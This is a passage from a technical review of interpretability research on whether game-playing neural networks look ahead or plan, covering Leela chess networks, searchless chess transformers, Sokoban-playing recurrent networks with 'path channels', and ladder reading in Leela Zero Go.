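Here *U* and *V* are learned matrices and *c* is a learned constant. The probe scores each square against *t*₁ and picks the one with the highest score. Applied after layer 12, it achieves the 92% accuracy mentioned earlier on held-out puzzles, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of Leela.

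An untrained network is a weak baseline. It shows that the probe cannot work out the answer from scrambled information about the pieces, but a trained network might make the answer easy to find without using that answer itself. It might, for example, mark every square from which a piece could give check, and a probe that knows the first move could learn to pick the most likely one. A probe on the weak network would be a useful comparison, since that network also represents chess positions but fails these puzzles. The case for look-ahead therefore rests mainly on the interventions. The probe adds evidence that the third move's square can be identified from the activations, which the patching results alone do not show.

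Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, the L12H12 test and the probe on the same network. Their probe reached 90% accuracy on solved puzzles. They also tested puzzles that Leela gets wrong because it finds the right move in an intermediate layer and then discards it. On these, the probe still reached up to 79%, and the interventions had similar but somewhat smaller effects. They built on Jenner and colleagues' code, so their study is a better check on the choice of puzzles than on the method.

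### Four and six plies ahead

Cruz extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which come four and six plies after the decision. He took the five-move lines from the existing puzzles and collected another 2,200 puzzles with lines of exactly seven moves. Because long puzzles are scarce, he relaxed the filter for the seven-move set, keeping puzzles where the weak network assigned the first move a probability of up to 20%.

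The table combines his results with Jenner and colleagues' figures for the third move.

| Move | Whose move | Plies after the decision | Effect of patching its landing square | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | Opponent | 1 | No significant direct effect | Accurate |
| 3rd | Leela's side | 2 | 1.88 on average | 92% |
| 4th | Opponent | 3 | No significant direct effect | Less accurate than for the 5th |
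| 5th | Leela's side | 4 | From barely visible to strong, depending on the puzzle | Less accurate than for the 3rd |
| 7th | Leela's side | 6 | Small | Slightly better than on an untrained network |

Cruz summarises this as look-ahead of up to seven moves, which is six plies after the decision. The evidence for the last two plies is weak, and Cruz places the seventh move near the network's limit.

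The averages hide large differences between types of puzzle. Cruz labels each puzzle with three digits, one for the landing square of each move. Moves that land on the same square share a digit, and each new square gets the next number. The knight puzzle is a 112, because the knight and the pawn that takes it both land on g6 and the rook lands elsewhere. In a 122, the opponent moves to a new square and the player captures there. In a 123, all three moves land on different squares.

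The third move's square matters most in 112 puzzles, less in 123 and least in 122. The fifth move follows the same order. Its square has a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the player gives up two pieces in turn before making the decisive move, but almost none in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move captures a piece that has just arrived. L12H12 also carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first's in 11223 puzzles. Cruz concludes that the head responds to a pattern of moves, wherever it occurs in the line. If the network had merely memorised separate rules for two and four plies, we would not expect it to use the same head for both.

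However, L12H12 behaves differently from Cruz's prediction in 12334 and 12344 puzzles, and for the seventh move the order holds only in part. Among the three-move puzzles, neither 122 nor 123 depends strongly on any single head. L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in longer lines that do not. So if Leela looks ahead, it does not use a single procedure for every position.

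### What the choice of puzzles can and cannot support

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, because they had to know which future line to look for, and a network that fails a puzzle might represent any of many wrong lines. Their figures therefore describe Leela at its best. They don't measure how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions, where a good move may need no calculation.

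The filter also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved. The effects were generally much weaker in the remaining 17% of selected puzzles. There, zeroing the one entry in L12H12 did less than zeroing all the others, the reverse of the main result. So the claim that this head carries information back from the third move applies mainly to sacrifices.

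Removing the puzzles that a weak network can solve doesn't guarantee that the rest require look-ahead either. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters as the weak network, so it can store many more patterns, including subtle ones, and might use them to solve many of the remaining puzzles without looking ahead.

### Why the opponent's reply has so little effect

The weak effect of the opponent's moves is harder to reconcile with look-ahead. In the knight puzzle, the rook's move gives mate only after the pawn has taken the knight, so a player who worked through the line would have to represent that capture. But Cruz found no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle from patching a distinct landing square of either opponent move (the second or fourth in the line).

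Jenner and colleagues suggest two reasons. The opponent's best reply is usually obvious in their puzzles, and suppressing it would not make the first move look worse. If Leela failed to represent the capture on g6, for example, it might treat the knight as safe there.

The method may also contribute. The team chose altered boards that spoil the winning move, but the opponent's most likely reply may be the same on the original and altered boards. If so, the reply's square would hold nearly the same information in both runs, and patching it would change little even if the network relied on it. Altered boards that change the reply while leaving the other moves legal would give a fairer test. In 112 puzzles, the reply also shares its square with the first move, so patching cannot separate their effects.

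Cruz's probes decoded the opponent's moves with high accuracy. This is consistent with these explanations, but also with Leela representing likely replies without using them here. So the evidence that Leela uses future moves covers only its own moves.

### Look-ahead or a learned pattern

A strong player who has seen many positions in which a knight is sacrificed on g6 and a rook then gives mate from h4 may recognise the sacrifice at a glance. Leela could have learned such patterns from millions of positions. The pattern would have to include h4, because the sacrifice works only if the rook can use that square. Patching h4 would then break the pattern, some attention head would have to connect h4 with g6, and a probe could learn the connection, so the main results would look much the same without look-ahead.

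Cruz acknowledges that his experiments cannot settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. They do rule out the simpler account that Leela scores the knight's move only by features of that move, such as a safe square or a fork. Leela's choice of the knight's move also depends on where the rook can go next. This dependence counts as look-ahead, even if Leela does not work out the position after each move in turn.

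Asking how general the mechanism is would be more informative than asking whether to call it a pattern. The same head matters across many sacrifices and at more than one distance, and the rook heads matter when the later move is a rook move. If Leela had stored thousands of separate motifs, we might expect different components to handle each one, so these results favour a reusable procedure over a list of memorised positions.

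A test by Cruz gives some evidence against look-ahead. He found no Lichess puzzle in which two different first moves both lead to mate in two after a sacrifice, so he composed some. Even in fairly simple ones, Leela did not always choose a mating move. L12H12 also connected the third move of one line with the first move of the other, which would be a mistake if the head were following each line separately. A procedure that worked through the moves should handle unfamiliar positions better. However, Cruz tried only a handful of positions. A larger test might use chess with slightly changed rules, as he suggests, because stored patterns would often give the wrong answer there.

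### Does Leela compare different lines?

To test whether Leela looks ahead along more than one line, Cruz selected puzzles in which it gives at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and at least 70% to each move that follows. The first and third moves of both lines had to land on different squares. He excluded checkmates because Leela seems to process them differently. Of about 4 million puzzles, 609 qualified.

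Patching the landing square of one line's first move made Leela more likely to choose the other line, which is unsurprising. Patching the landing square of that line's third move often had the same effect. These results held whichever of the two lines was patched. This is good evidence that Leela can represent two lines in the same forward pass and that both affect its output. The separate results come from small samples of 36 to 111 puzzles, and the effects are smaller than those for single lines.

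This result is weaker evidence that the network compares the two lines. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers the score of B's first move raises the probability of A's. That would happen even if the network assessed each line separately. Detecting a comparison would require checking whether patching B's line changes the score of A's first move before the scores are converted to probabilities. The attention results suggest separate assessment, since L12H12 connected the third move with the first within each line but not between lines.

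A newer Leela network called BT4 also seems to assess its candidate moves separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke its MLPs and attention into sparse features. For each of BT4's top two moves in a position, they listed the 100 features that most affected the move's probability. On average, only 7% of the features on either list were on both, though this was more than the 0.17% expected for random lists. In positions where BT4 strongly preferred one move, removing an earlier feature changed later features for the same move by an average of 67%, and later features for the other move by 2%.

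Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. But the lists cover alternative first moves, not the moves that would follow them, and a network that scored each move by heuristics could produce lists that are just as separate. The policy head makes such separation more likely, because it computes each move's score from only two squares. Lin and colleagues also report that their method recovers the look-ahead effect in one position, so the effect is probably not limited to the older network.

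In another of their positions, BT4 behaves unlike an ordinary search. White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%. When Lin and colleagues removed White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. Suppressing the feature that detects the g2 pawn had almost the same effect. They attribute this to the pawn making the position seem defensively stable, which favoured a cautious move. A search that tried every move and looked for checkmate would have found the queen move with or without the g2 pawn.

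So if search only means that several lines affect the choice of move, Cruz's 609 puzzles provide some evidence for it. They provide no evidence that the network does what Leela's own tree search does, which is to judge the positions at the ends of lines and use the results to decide where to look next. The experiments also could not have shown whether the network checks a move against several replies, an essential part of chess search, because the filters kept only puzzles with one likely reply to each candidate move. Testing for this would take positions in which the opponent has two good replies and the first move works only if the player has an answer to both.

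## Chess networks without search: playing strength and overridden solutions

The experiments on Leela intervened inside the network, mostly on puzzles it had solved, to test whether it was calculating internally. Playing strength is easier to measure and covers whole games, but it is much weaker evidence of how a network picks its moves. Chess engines play well because they search, but a network that plays well without search may not be calculating internally.

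### A transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations

The best-known example dates from 2024. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million human games from Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to reproduce these 15 billion estimates. The network receives a board and one legal move *m*, and gives a probability to each of 128 ranges of win percentage *z*. To play, the researchers run it once per legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and choose

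the move *m* with the highest Σ *z* · P(*z* | board, *m*)

A program outside the network lists the possible first moves. If the network takes the opponent's replies and later moves into account, it has to do so within one forward pass.

The network reached a rating of 2895 against humans in Lichess blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level. The network also matched every move of the solution in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. AlphaZero, an earlier chess program, solved 95.6% with a search of 400 simulations per move, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network cannot have memorised most of the answers, but it could have learned general patterns, such as typical sacrifices, that apply to new positions.

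Look-ahead needs several steps of computation, so the number of layers might matter. Ruoss and colleagues varied it in smaller networks while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32, so it didn't rise consistently with depth. The deeper networks' higher scores may not come from look-ahead, since recognising complex patterns also takes several layers.

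### Limits of the 2895 rating

The same network was rated only 2299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on. The two groups of players seldom meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. Bots may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Strong players who reviewed its games found that most of its losses to bots each came from a single tactical blunder, as one would expect from a player that calculates unreliably.

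The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Every forced mate had a win percentage of 100% in the training data, so training gave the network no reason to favor a mate in three over a mate in five, and it sometimes switched between the two without completing either. When the network scored its five best moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the researchers used Stockfish to choose among them, so the rating of 2895 includes some help from a search engine. The network's input also leaves out the earlier moves of the game, so it cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which is a draw. The researchers corrected for this, but only one move ahead.

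Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because their ratings come from online blitz or games between engines, and nobody has tested them at classical time controls. They also fine-tuned BT4, the newer Leela network that Lin and colleagues studied, in several ways. The version trained only on puzzles improved most at tactics, but its playing strength fell by about 260 rating points, a gap at which the weaker player should score about 18%. Puzzles with one winning move test calculation more directly than games do, so a high rating may depend a lot on good judgement of quiet positions.

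### Unfamiliar positions and rule variants

A network that relies on familiar patterns should get worse in unfamiliar positions, even if the pieces move as usual. Chess960 is a way to test this because it shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game, which makes memorised openings useless. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network, with 9 million parameters, was rated 1539 against bots in Chess960, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess. They did not report the same test for the large network.

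Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, ran a broader set of tests on a 270-million-parameter network. They trained it on the same positions, but to output Stockfish's best move in a single pass, and left out 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn has been promoted, such as those with three white queens. On puzzles containing such positions, the network chose Stockfish's top move 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on ordinary puzzles. It got the whole solution right on 54.7% of these puzzles and 58.8% of ordinary ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, both differences could be due to chance.

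It did much worse in whole games of Chess960. In an ordinary chess tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish, the network finished 115 rating points above the level-2 version. In Chess960 it finished 124 points below the same opponent, even though full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. On Lichess, where it played humans as well as bots, its ratings in the two games were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that humans also depend on patterns and memorised openings, so they and the network both play worse in Chess960, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games.

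In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network finished last, though it won 76 of its 250 games as Black. It could have won some of those just by tending to capture pieces. The most extreme test used boards with up to 15 white knights. The network still made a legal move 90.2% of the time, but its move was among Stockfish's top ten in only 13.8% of positions. By a rough count, such boards have about 60 legal moves, so a random legal move would be in the top ten about as often. Many of those moves may also win, so agreement with Stockfish is a poor measure here.

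These tests suggest that learned patterns account for much of the networks' strength in whole games. The results on puzzles with promoted pieces are consistent with calculation over a few moves, although a network could also recognise a familiar motif in a puzzle that happens to include an extra queen. The decline in Chess960 does not rule out look-ahead either. A player who looks ahead still has to judge the positions at the ends of the lines, and that judgement could fail in unfamiliar positions even if the look-ahead works normally.

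### Reading a move from each layer

A wrong move alone doesn't show which part of the computation failed. To find out, Sandmann and colleagues read off the move that Leela would have chosen at each layer. They adapted the logit lens, which takes an extra step in Leela because the network rescales its activations *h* after each attention or MLP step *F*:

new *h* = norm(α*h* + *F*(*h*))

Here α is a constant of about 2.34. To read the choice after a given layer, the researchers set *F*(*h*) to zero in all later layers, kept the rescaling, and passed the result for all 64 squares to the policy head. They did not train a decoder for each layer, because a decoder trained to match the final output would tend to hide any disagreement with it.

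The method was checked by playing games between the moves read from different layers. The moves read before the first layer earned a rating of 351. The rating rose to 993 by layer 5 and only to 1117 by layer 11, then jumped to 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 at layer 14, the last. The moves read from intermediate layers are therefore meaningful choices, though much weaker than the final layer's.

In one puzzle, Leela's top-ranked move changes several times from layer to layer. Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 and then giving mate with the rook on h6. In early readings, captures rank highest. The knight move ranks first at layer 6, with a probability of 26.7%, but by layer 9 it has fallen behind a queen check that only loses the queen. At layer 12, an immediate rook move to h6 ranks first. The knight move returns to the top at layer 13 and ends with a probability of 87.5%.

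### Correct moves that Leela discards

In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, the right move ranks first in an intermediate layer but then falls behind another move. Using Jenner and colleagues' filters for puzzles likely to need look-ahead, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the right first move had been played, so Leela could complete the line if it started correctly.

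The solutions are mostly aggressive. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involves a sacrifice, and almost half of the lines end in checkmate. In 68.3% of the puzzles, Leela replaces the solution with a quiet move. When the researchers ran Leela's value head on the positions after both moves, it rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0% of cases. Those runs start one ply after the decision, so they show that Leela can identify the better move after it is played, but not that it made this comparison when choosing.

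A layer could also have picked the right move by accident. Early layers favour captures, and 77.9% of the correct moves are captures, so a simple preference for captures would sometimes give the solution. But 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles are still solved after the last attention step, just before the final MLP, which is evidence against this explanation.

The look-ahead tests still gave positive results on these puzzles, although the probe's accuracy was 79% instead of 90%. Probes on an untrained network also did worse on them, so part of that gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves. In one mate-in-two puzzle, Leela gave the right move a probability of only 5.8%. Deleting the single attention entry in head L12H12 that links the third move's square to the first's reduced that probability to 1.0%.

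The most direct evidence that look-ahead produced the discarded solutions comes from a subset of the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues selected those in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the network ranked the right move first at layer 13. Deleting that one attention entry removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, so look-ahead decided the intermediate choice in those puzzles. In the rest, other heads may carry the same information, or heuristics may also support the move.

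### Steering against safe play

Because Leela tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, the researchers suspected a learned preference for safety. They measured it with concepts from an older version of Stockfish, such as the safety of one's own king, each of which gives a position a score *c*. If the reading at layer ℓ gives move *m* a probability π_ℓ(*m*), the layer's preference for the concept is

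Σ π_ℓ(*m*) · (*c* after *m* − *c* before *m*)

Early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the errors, Sandmann and colleagues used ordinary positions instead of puzzles to calculate which direction in activation space most increases Leela's final preference for each concept. They then steered Leela against these preferences. The best result came from making Leela less responsive to the opponent's threats at layer 13, which led it to solve 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 correct solutions and lost 129, while random directions had much smaller effects.

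This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that steering works by recovering a solution Leela had already found. With steering, Leela solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Making Leela more aggressive therefore helps even when no earlier layer had chosen the right move, as expected in puzzles full of sacrifices. The higher rate on forgotten puzzles suggests that having found the solution earlier also helps.

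A preference for safe moves may still help in ordinary games. The final layer improves Leela's rating by about 600 points, so playing the layer-13 move instead would be a poor fix.

### What the training target would have been

Leela's policy head learns to imitate a search, but that search rarely favored the quiet moves in the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search from training on each puzzle. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. Layer 13 was closer to this search target than the final output was in 77.5% of puzzles.

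Training on these positions would therefore have pushed Leela towards the solution. The researchers think the positions most likely never occurred in training, and that Leela has a preference that works well in typical positions but fails in these rare ones. In normal play, a full search usually corrects the error, but the engine has to search more than it would with the policy read from layer 13.

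### What mistakes reveal about look-ahead

A wrong move therefore does not show that the network failed to look ahead, which weakens some of the evidence against look-ahead in chess networks. When Leela missed mates in Cruz's composed positions, or BT4 did not play an immediate mate, the network might have represented the winning line and then favoured a safer move. Lin and colleagues' explanation for BT4's choice is consistent with this. Reading out the network's preferred move at each layer would help to test it.

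Even when a look-ahead mechanism works, the network may not play the move it supports. If someone had found the connection between the third move and the first in a forgotten puzzle and predicted from it that Leela would sacrifice, they would have been wrong. To predict behaviour from a mechanism, researchers also need to know what competes with it and how strongly.

Sandmann and colleagues ran their causal tests on a single network. They found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but did not test whether look-ahead or a preference for safety caused them. All of these networks rescale their activations the same way, so the effect might depend on that design. They also do not know how the tested network implements the preference, and the Stockfish concepts only approximate whatever it represents.

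BT4's mistakes offer some indirect support. Miłosz and colleagues found that the winning move was its second choice in 71% of the puzzles it failed. They then trained it further through self-play without search, penalising it for dropping moves it had originally rated as promising. Its accuracy on mate-in-four puzzles rose from 77% to 81%, but it solved no new puzzles where the original network had given the solution a probability below about 5%. These results fit the idea that BT4 often finds the right move but ranks it slightly too low. The same pattern could arise without any override, though, because a network that rates two moves about equally can also rank the right one second.

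## Plans inside networks that play Sokoban and Go

The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied starts from scratch on each new board. A network that kept its activations from one move to the next could continue working on the same plan. Researchers have studied such a network in the puzzle game Sokoban and traced much of its planning to individual weights.

### A game of irreversible mistakes

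In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. Pushing the first box onto the nearest target can also block the way for the others, and the player may not notice until many moves later. The standard levels have four boxes and an 8 × 8 playing area.

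Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) on this game. Each layer holds a set of numbers for every square of the grid and updates them from the numbers on that square and its neighbours. The version that later studies examined most, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, which gives nine layers of computation per move. Each run is called a tick. The network is recurrent, so its numbers carry over to the next tick and the next move.

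DRC learned by trial and error. It received a large reward for solving a level, a small one for each box it put on a target, and a small penalty for every step. Guez and colleagues call the training model-free because they gave the network no simulator of the game and no search procedure. After a billion steps, the network solved 99% of the test levels. A ResNet, which has a fixed number of layers and no memory, solved 96%, and I2A, an architecture designed to simulate future moves, solved 84%.

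Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, and one of their criteria was that a planner should benefit from more time. They made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so it processed the same board for longer. It then solved about 5% more of a harder set of levels.

The benefit from waiting shows that the network spreads useful computation over several steps, but it doesn't show that this computation is a plan. A fixed set of reactions to the board should not improve with waiting. However, the network may also need time just to process the whole board, because each layer mostly passes information between neighbouring squares.

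### Thinking time and pacing

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) and found a similar benefit in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Six steps of standing still raised the network's success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. Waiting helped most on levels with long solutions. Some levels the network solved only after waiting. Without the wait, it put the first box on a target in these levels about four steps too early. The extra time therefore seems to stop the network from making quick gains that leave the rest of the level impossible.

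Even when nobody forces it to wait, the network often walks in a loop back to its starting point without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 of these loops on medium levels, most of them within the first five steps. Every step reduces the reward, so training should have removed the loops unless they helped.

The loops appear to help by giving the network more time to compute. When the researchers forced the network to wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. They also replaced individual loops with the same number of waiting steps, and in at least 60% of levels the network then followed its original route for 30 steps or more. They then trained new networks that could choose to wait for a smaller penalty than moving. These networks waited more often as the penalty for waiting shrank, while the total time they spent on loops and waits stayed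 about the same. Some loops are probably accidental, but these results would be hard to explain if most were.

### A plan that researchers can watch forming

Researchers need to look inside the network to find out what it computes in this time. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning only if it forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence its actions.

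They trained probes to predict two facts about each square of the board:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does.

Each probe chooses between five answers, the four directions and "never". It uses only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square, and scores each answer *k* by multiplying those numbers *g* by a learned list of weights:

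score of *k* = *w*_k · *g*

With only 160 weights, the probe has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. It did far better than a probe given only the raw contents of the square. That baseline is weak, though, because it has no information about the walls, boxes and targets elsewhere on the board. The network's numbers could contain that information without containing a plan.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several grew at once. In one level, the arrows first traced an impossible short route, then a longer one that worked. In another, the network changed which box it would push to which target. Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as evaluation. The examples are suggestive, but they were selected, and they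 don't show what caused the routes to change.

The average results support the idea that the network builds its plan gradually. When it was forced to wait for five steps, or 15 ticks, the probes' predictions became steadily more accurate. Using similar probes, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan also grows faster during loops, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37 at matched times outside loops. The plan was also less accurate when a loop began, with an F1 score of 51% compared with 68%, so the network tends to enter loops when its plan is poor.

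Their box probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. These 50 steps are not comparable to 50 plies of chess, because Sokoban has no opponent, many steps are just walking, and the probe predicts the direction of the next push from a square but not when it will happen.

### Changing the route

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these representations. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one. To change its route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the weights for one direction to a square at the start of the long route:

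new *g* = *g* + *w*_k

The agent had to walk to a different part of the board in one set of levels and push a box to a target in the other. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates in 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Random directions of about the same size were the baseline.

| Route changed | Direction added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
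|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked quite well on average, but their results varied widely. Only two routes were available, so almost anything that puts the network off the short route may send it along the long one. The probe's directions worked much more reliably. The researchers had marked only the beginning of the long route, yet the network completed most of it, so it must have worked out the rest itself.

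Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, trying to change single moves on difficult standard levels. Interventions on the box representation produced the intended direction 49.3% of the time. The success rate rose to 82.5% under a lenient measure that counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. They adopted this measure because interventions often failed when the push would have left a box stuck. When they stopped intervening, the network usually returned to a better plan.

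Interventions on the agent's route had much less effect here, at 7.1% and 20.7%. The apparent conflict with the first row of the table may arise because the agent was only walking in Bush and colleagues' levels. A later study of the same network suggests that the agent's route matters only when the agent is not pushing a box, and that the box's route determines the agent's steps when it is.

### When planning appears in training

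Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million training steps, up to 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the plan and how many more levels the network solved after waiting five steps. Copies with a more readable plan benefited more from waiting. Both measures could increase because the network was getting better at the game, so this correlation is weaker evidence of planning than the interventions are. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, most of the benefit from waiting appeared in the first 70 million of 2 billion training steps.

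### Path channels

A probe combines many activations, and some of them may only be correlated with the plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler description of how the network represents its plan. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 that they call path channels. In 20 of these, a strong activation on a square means that the agent will push a box from there in one particular direction. Another ten represent the agent's own steps, and the other 29 combine several directions.

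They tested this classification by erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing the same number of path channels, chosen at random, reduced it by 41.3%. The network therefore relies heavily on its stored plan and does not just work out each move anew.

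Some path channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others predict moves about ten to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The prediction of the later push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier push, and then moves to a short-term channel.

### How a path grows and how it disappears

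The network builds these paths with kernels, small grids of weights that pass activation from each square to its neighbours. Suppose a box stands on the first square of a straight corridor and the target is on the sixth. One set of kernels responds to the box and the target by activating "push right" on squares 1 and 5. The plan extension kernels then extend the path from both ends, forward from 1 to 2 and backward from 5 to 4. The path is complete when they reach square 3.

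Other kernels let a path turn corners by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so a path tends to go straight until something blocks it. Negative signals from walls and targets stop the path from growing too far. The kernels thus encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of the rules of the game, although the network was never trained to predict the next board.

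The same kernels remove a path that fails. When a path runs into a wall, the activation there becomes strongly negative, and the kernels carry this signal back along the path. The last few steps fade, so a different path can grow from an earlier junction. In one large level, the researchers changed the activations at the wall from negative to positive. The path then continued through the wall, and the network did not find the real solution.

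They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at places where a step of the plan was next to a negative activation and about to fade. Making that activation positive kept the step from fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but in only 48.9% of cases in short-term ones. They suggest that negative activations in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as determining which of two directions a box will take.

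### Choosing between routes

In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They could not find any representation of how good each plan was. The benefit of waiting also did not depend on how many positions the standard search algorithm A* had to examine to solve the level.

The work on path channels, however, found that the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on each square. In a level with two equally good routes, the channels for both were active at first, and the slightly stronger channel suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both stayed active. So the network can represent competing routes at the same time and has a mechanism for choosing one.

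The network normally takes short routes because they take less time to build, not because it compares their lengths. The researchers started it with two partly built routes, one 13 steps long and the other seven. When each was two squares short of completion, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left, it chose the shorter. If search means comparing several possible lines of play, this is a simple kind of search, in which routes compete and the network usually follows the first one to form a strong connection.

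On levels much larger than those in training, the path activations also faded after 10 to 15 squares. The network could solve zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones, however long it waited. Multiplying the weights that extend and maintain paths by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 × 25, which is good evidence that the researchers understood the cause of the failure. With a factor of 1.4, however, a plan could get stuck in a loop.

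Their account does not yet explain what determines when the network leaves one box and moves another, or why shifting an apparently irrelevant obstacle by one square sometimes changes the plan.

### Other networks and fixed depth

Three teams have each trained their own DRC network and found that extra time helps it. The evidence that DRC represents a plan and uses it comes from two of these teams, which worked at about the same time. They shared an author and much of the probe design, so their results are not fully independent. All the evidence for path channels comes from one team. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and extension kernels in four more networks of the same design, and competition between directions in most of them.

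A smaller version with one layer and one tick also has a readable plan and paces at the start of levels, but its plan is less accurate far into the future. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a DRC network that plays Mini PacMan, but leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

The ResNet is the most informative comparison because it has no memory. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict its box moves with an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the result for DRC(3,3). The predictions improved through the early and middle layers but not from one move to the next. They call this plan causal, but the results they give for it are probe scores. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet. So a network of fixed depth can probably form a long plan in a single pass, without recurrence.

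The ResNet cannot do more computation on a difficult board. Neither can a transformer such as Leela, although attention lets it connect distant squares in one layer, which a 3 × 3 kernel cannot do. After the same amount of training, the ResNet solved 59.4% of medium levels and DRC(3,3) solved 76.6%, although the ResNet has more than twice as many parameters. Six steps of waiting give DRC(3,3) another 54 layers of computation. Unlike a language model's chain of thought, this extra computation leaves no record of the plan except in the network's activations.

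### Ladders in Go

Go has a pattern, called a ladder, that seems to require a very long calculation. A player captures a group of stones by filling its last liberty (an empty point next to the group). In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with one liberty, the defender extends the group to gain another, and the attacker fills that one too. These moves repeat, forming a staircase of stones across the board until it reaches the edge, where the defender loses the whole group. The group can escape if another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies in the way. The Go player xela notes in the forum post *How LZ reads out ladders* that reading a ladder can take about 60 moves.

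*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) studied how Leela Zero's network handles ladders without tree search. Leela Zero is an open reproduction of the Go program AlphaGo Zero, and its network has 40 blocks of layers. Du made 50 pairs of boards, each with one board that had a ladder breaker and one that did not. The network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one, so a distant stone strongly affects the move's probability.

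To locate this judgement, Du patched activations from the board with a breaker into the board without one, and measured how much of the difference each patch reproduced:

effect = (patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)

Each term is the log probability of the ladder move. Patching only channel 118 in the first five blocks reproduced 79.9% of the difference, while patching the next most important channel reproduced 15.7%. The network therefore completes most of its evaluation of the ladder in the first eighth of its depth.

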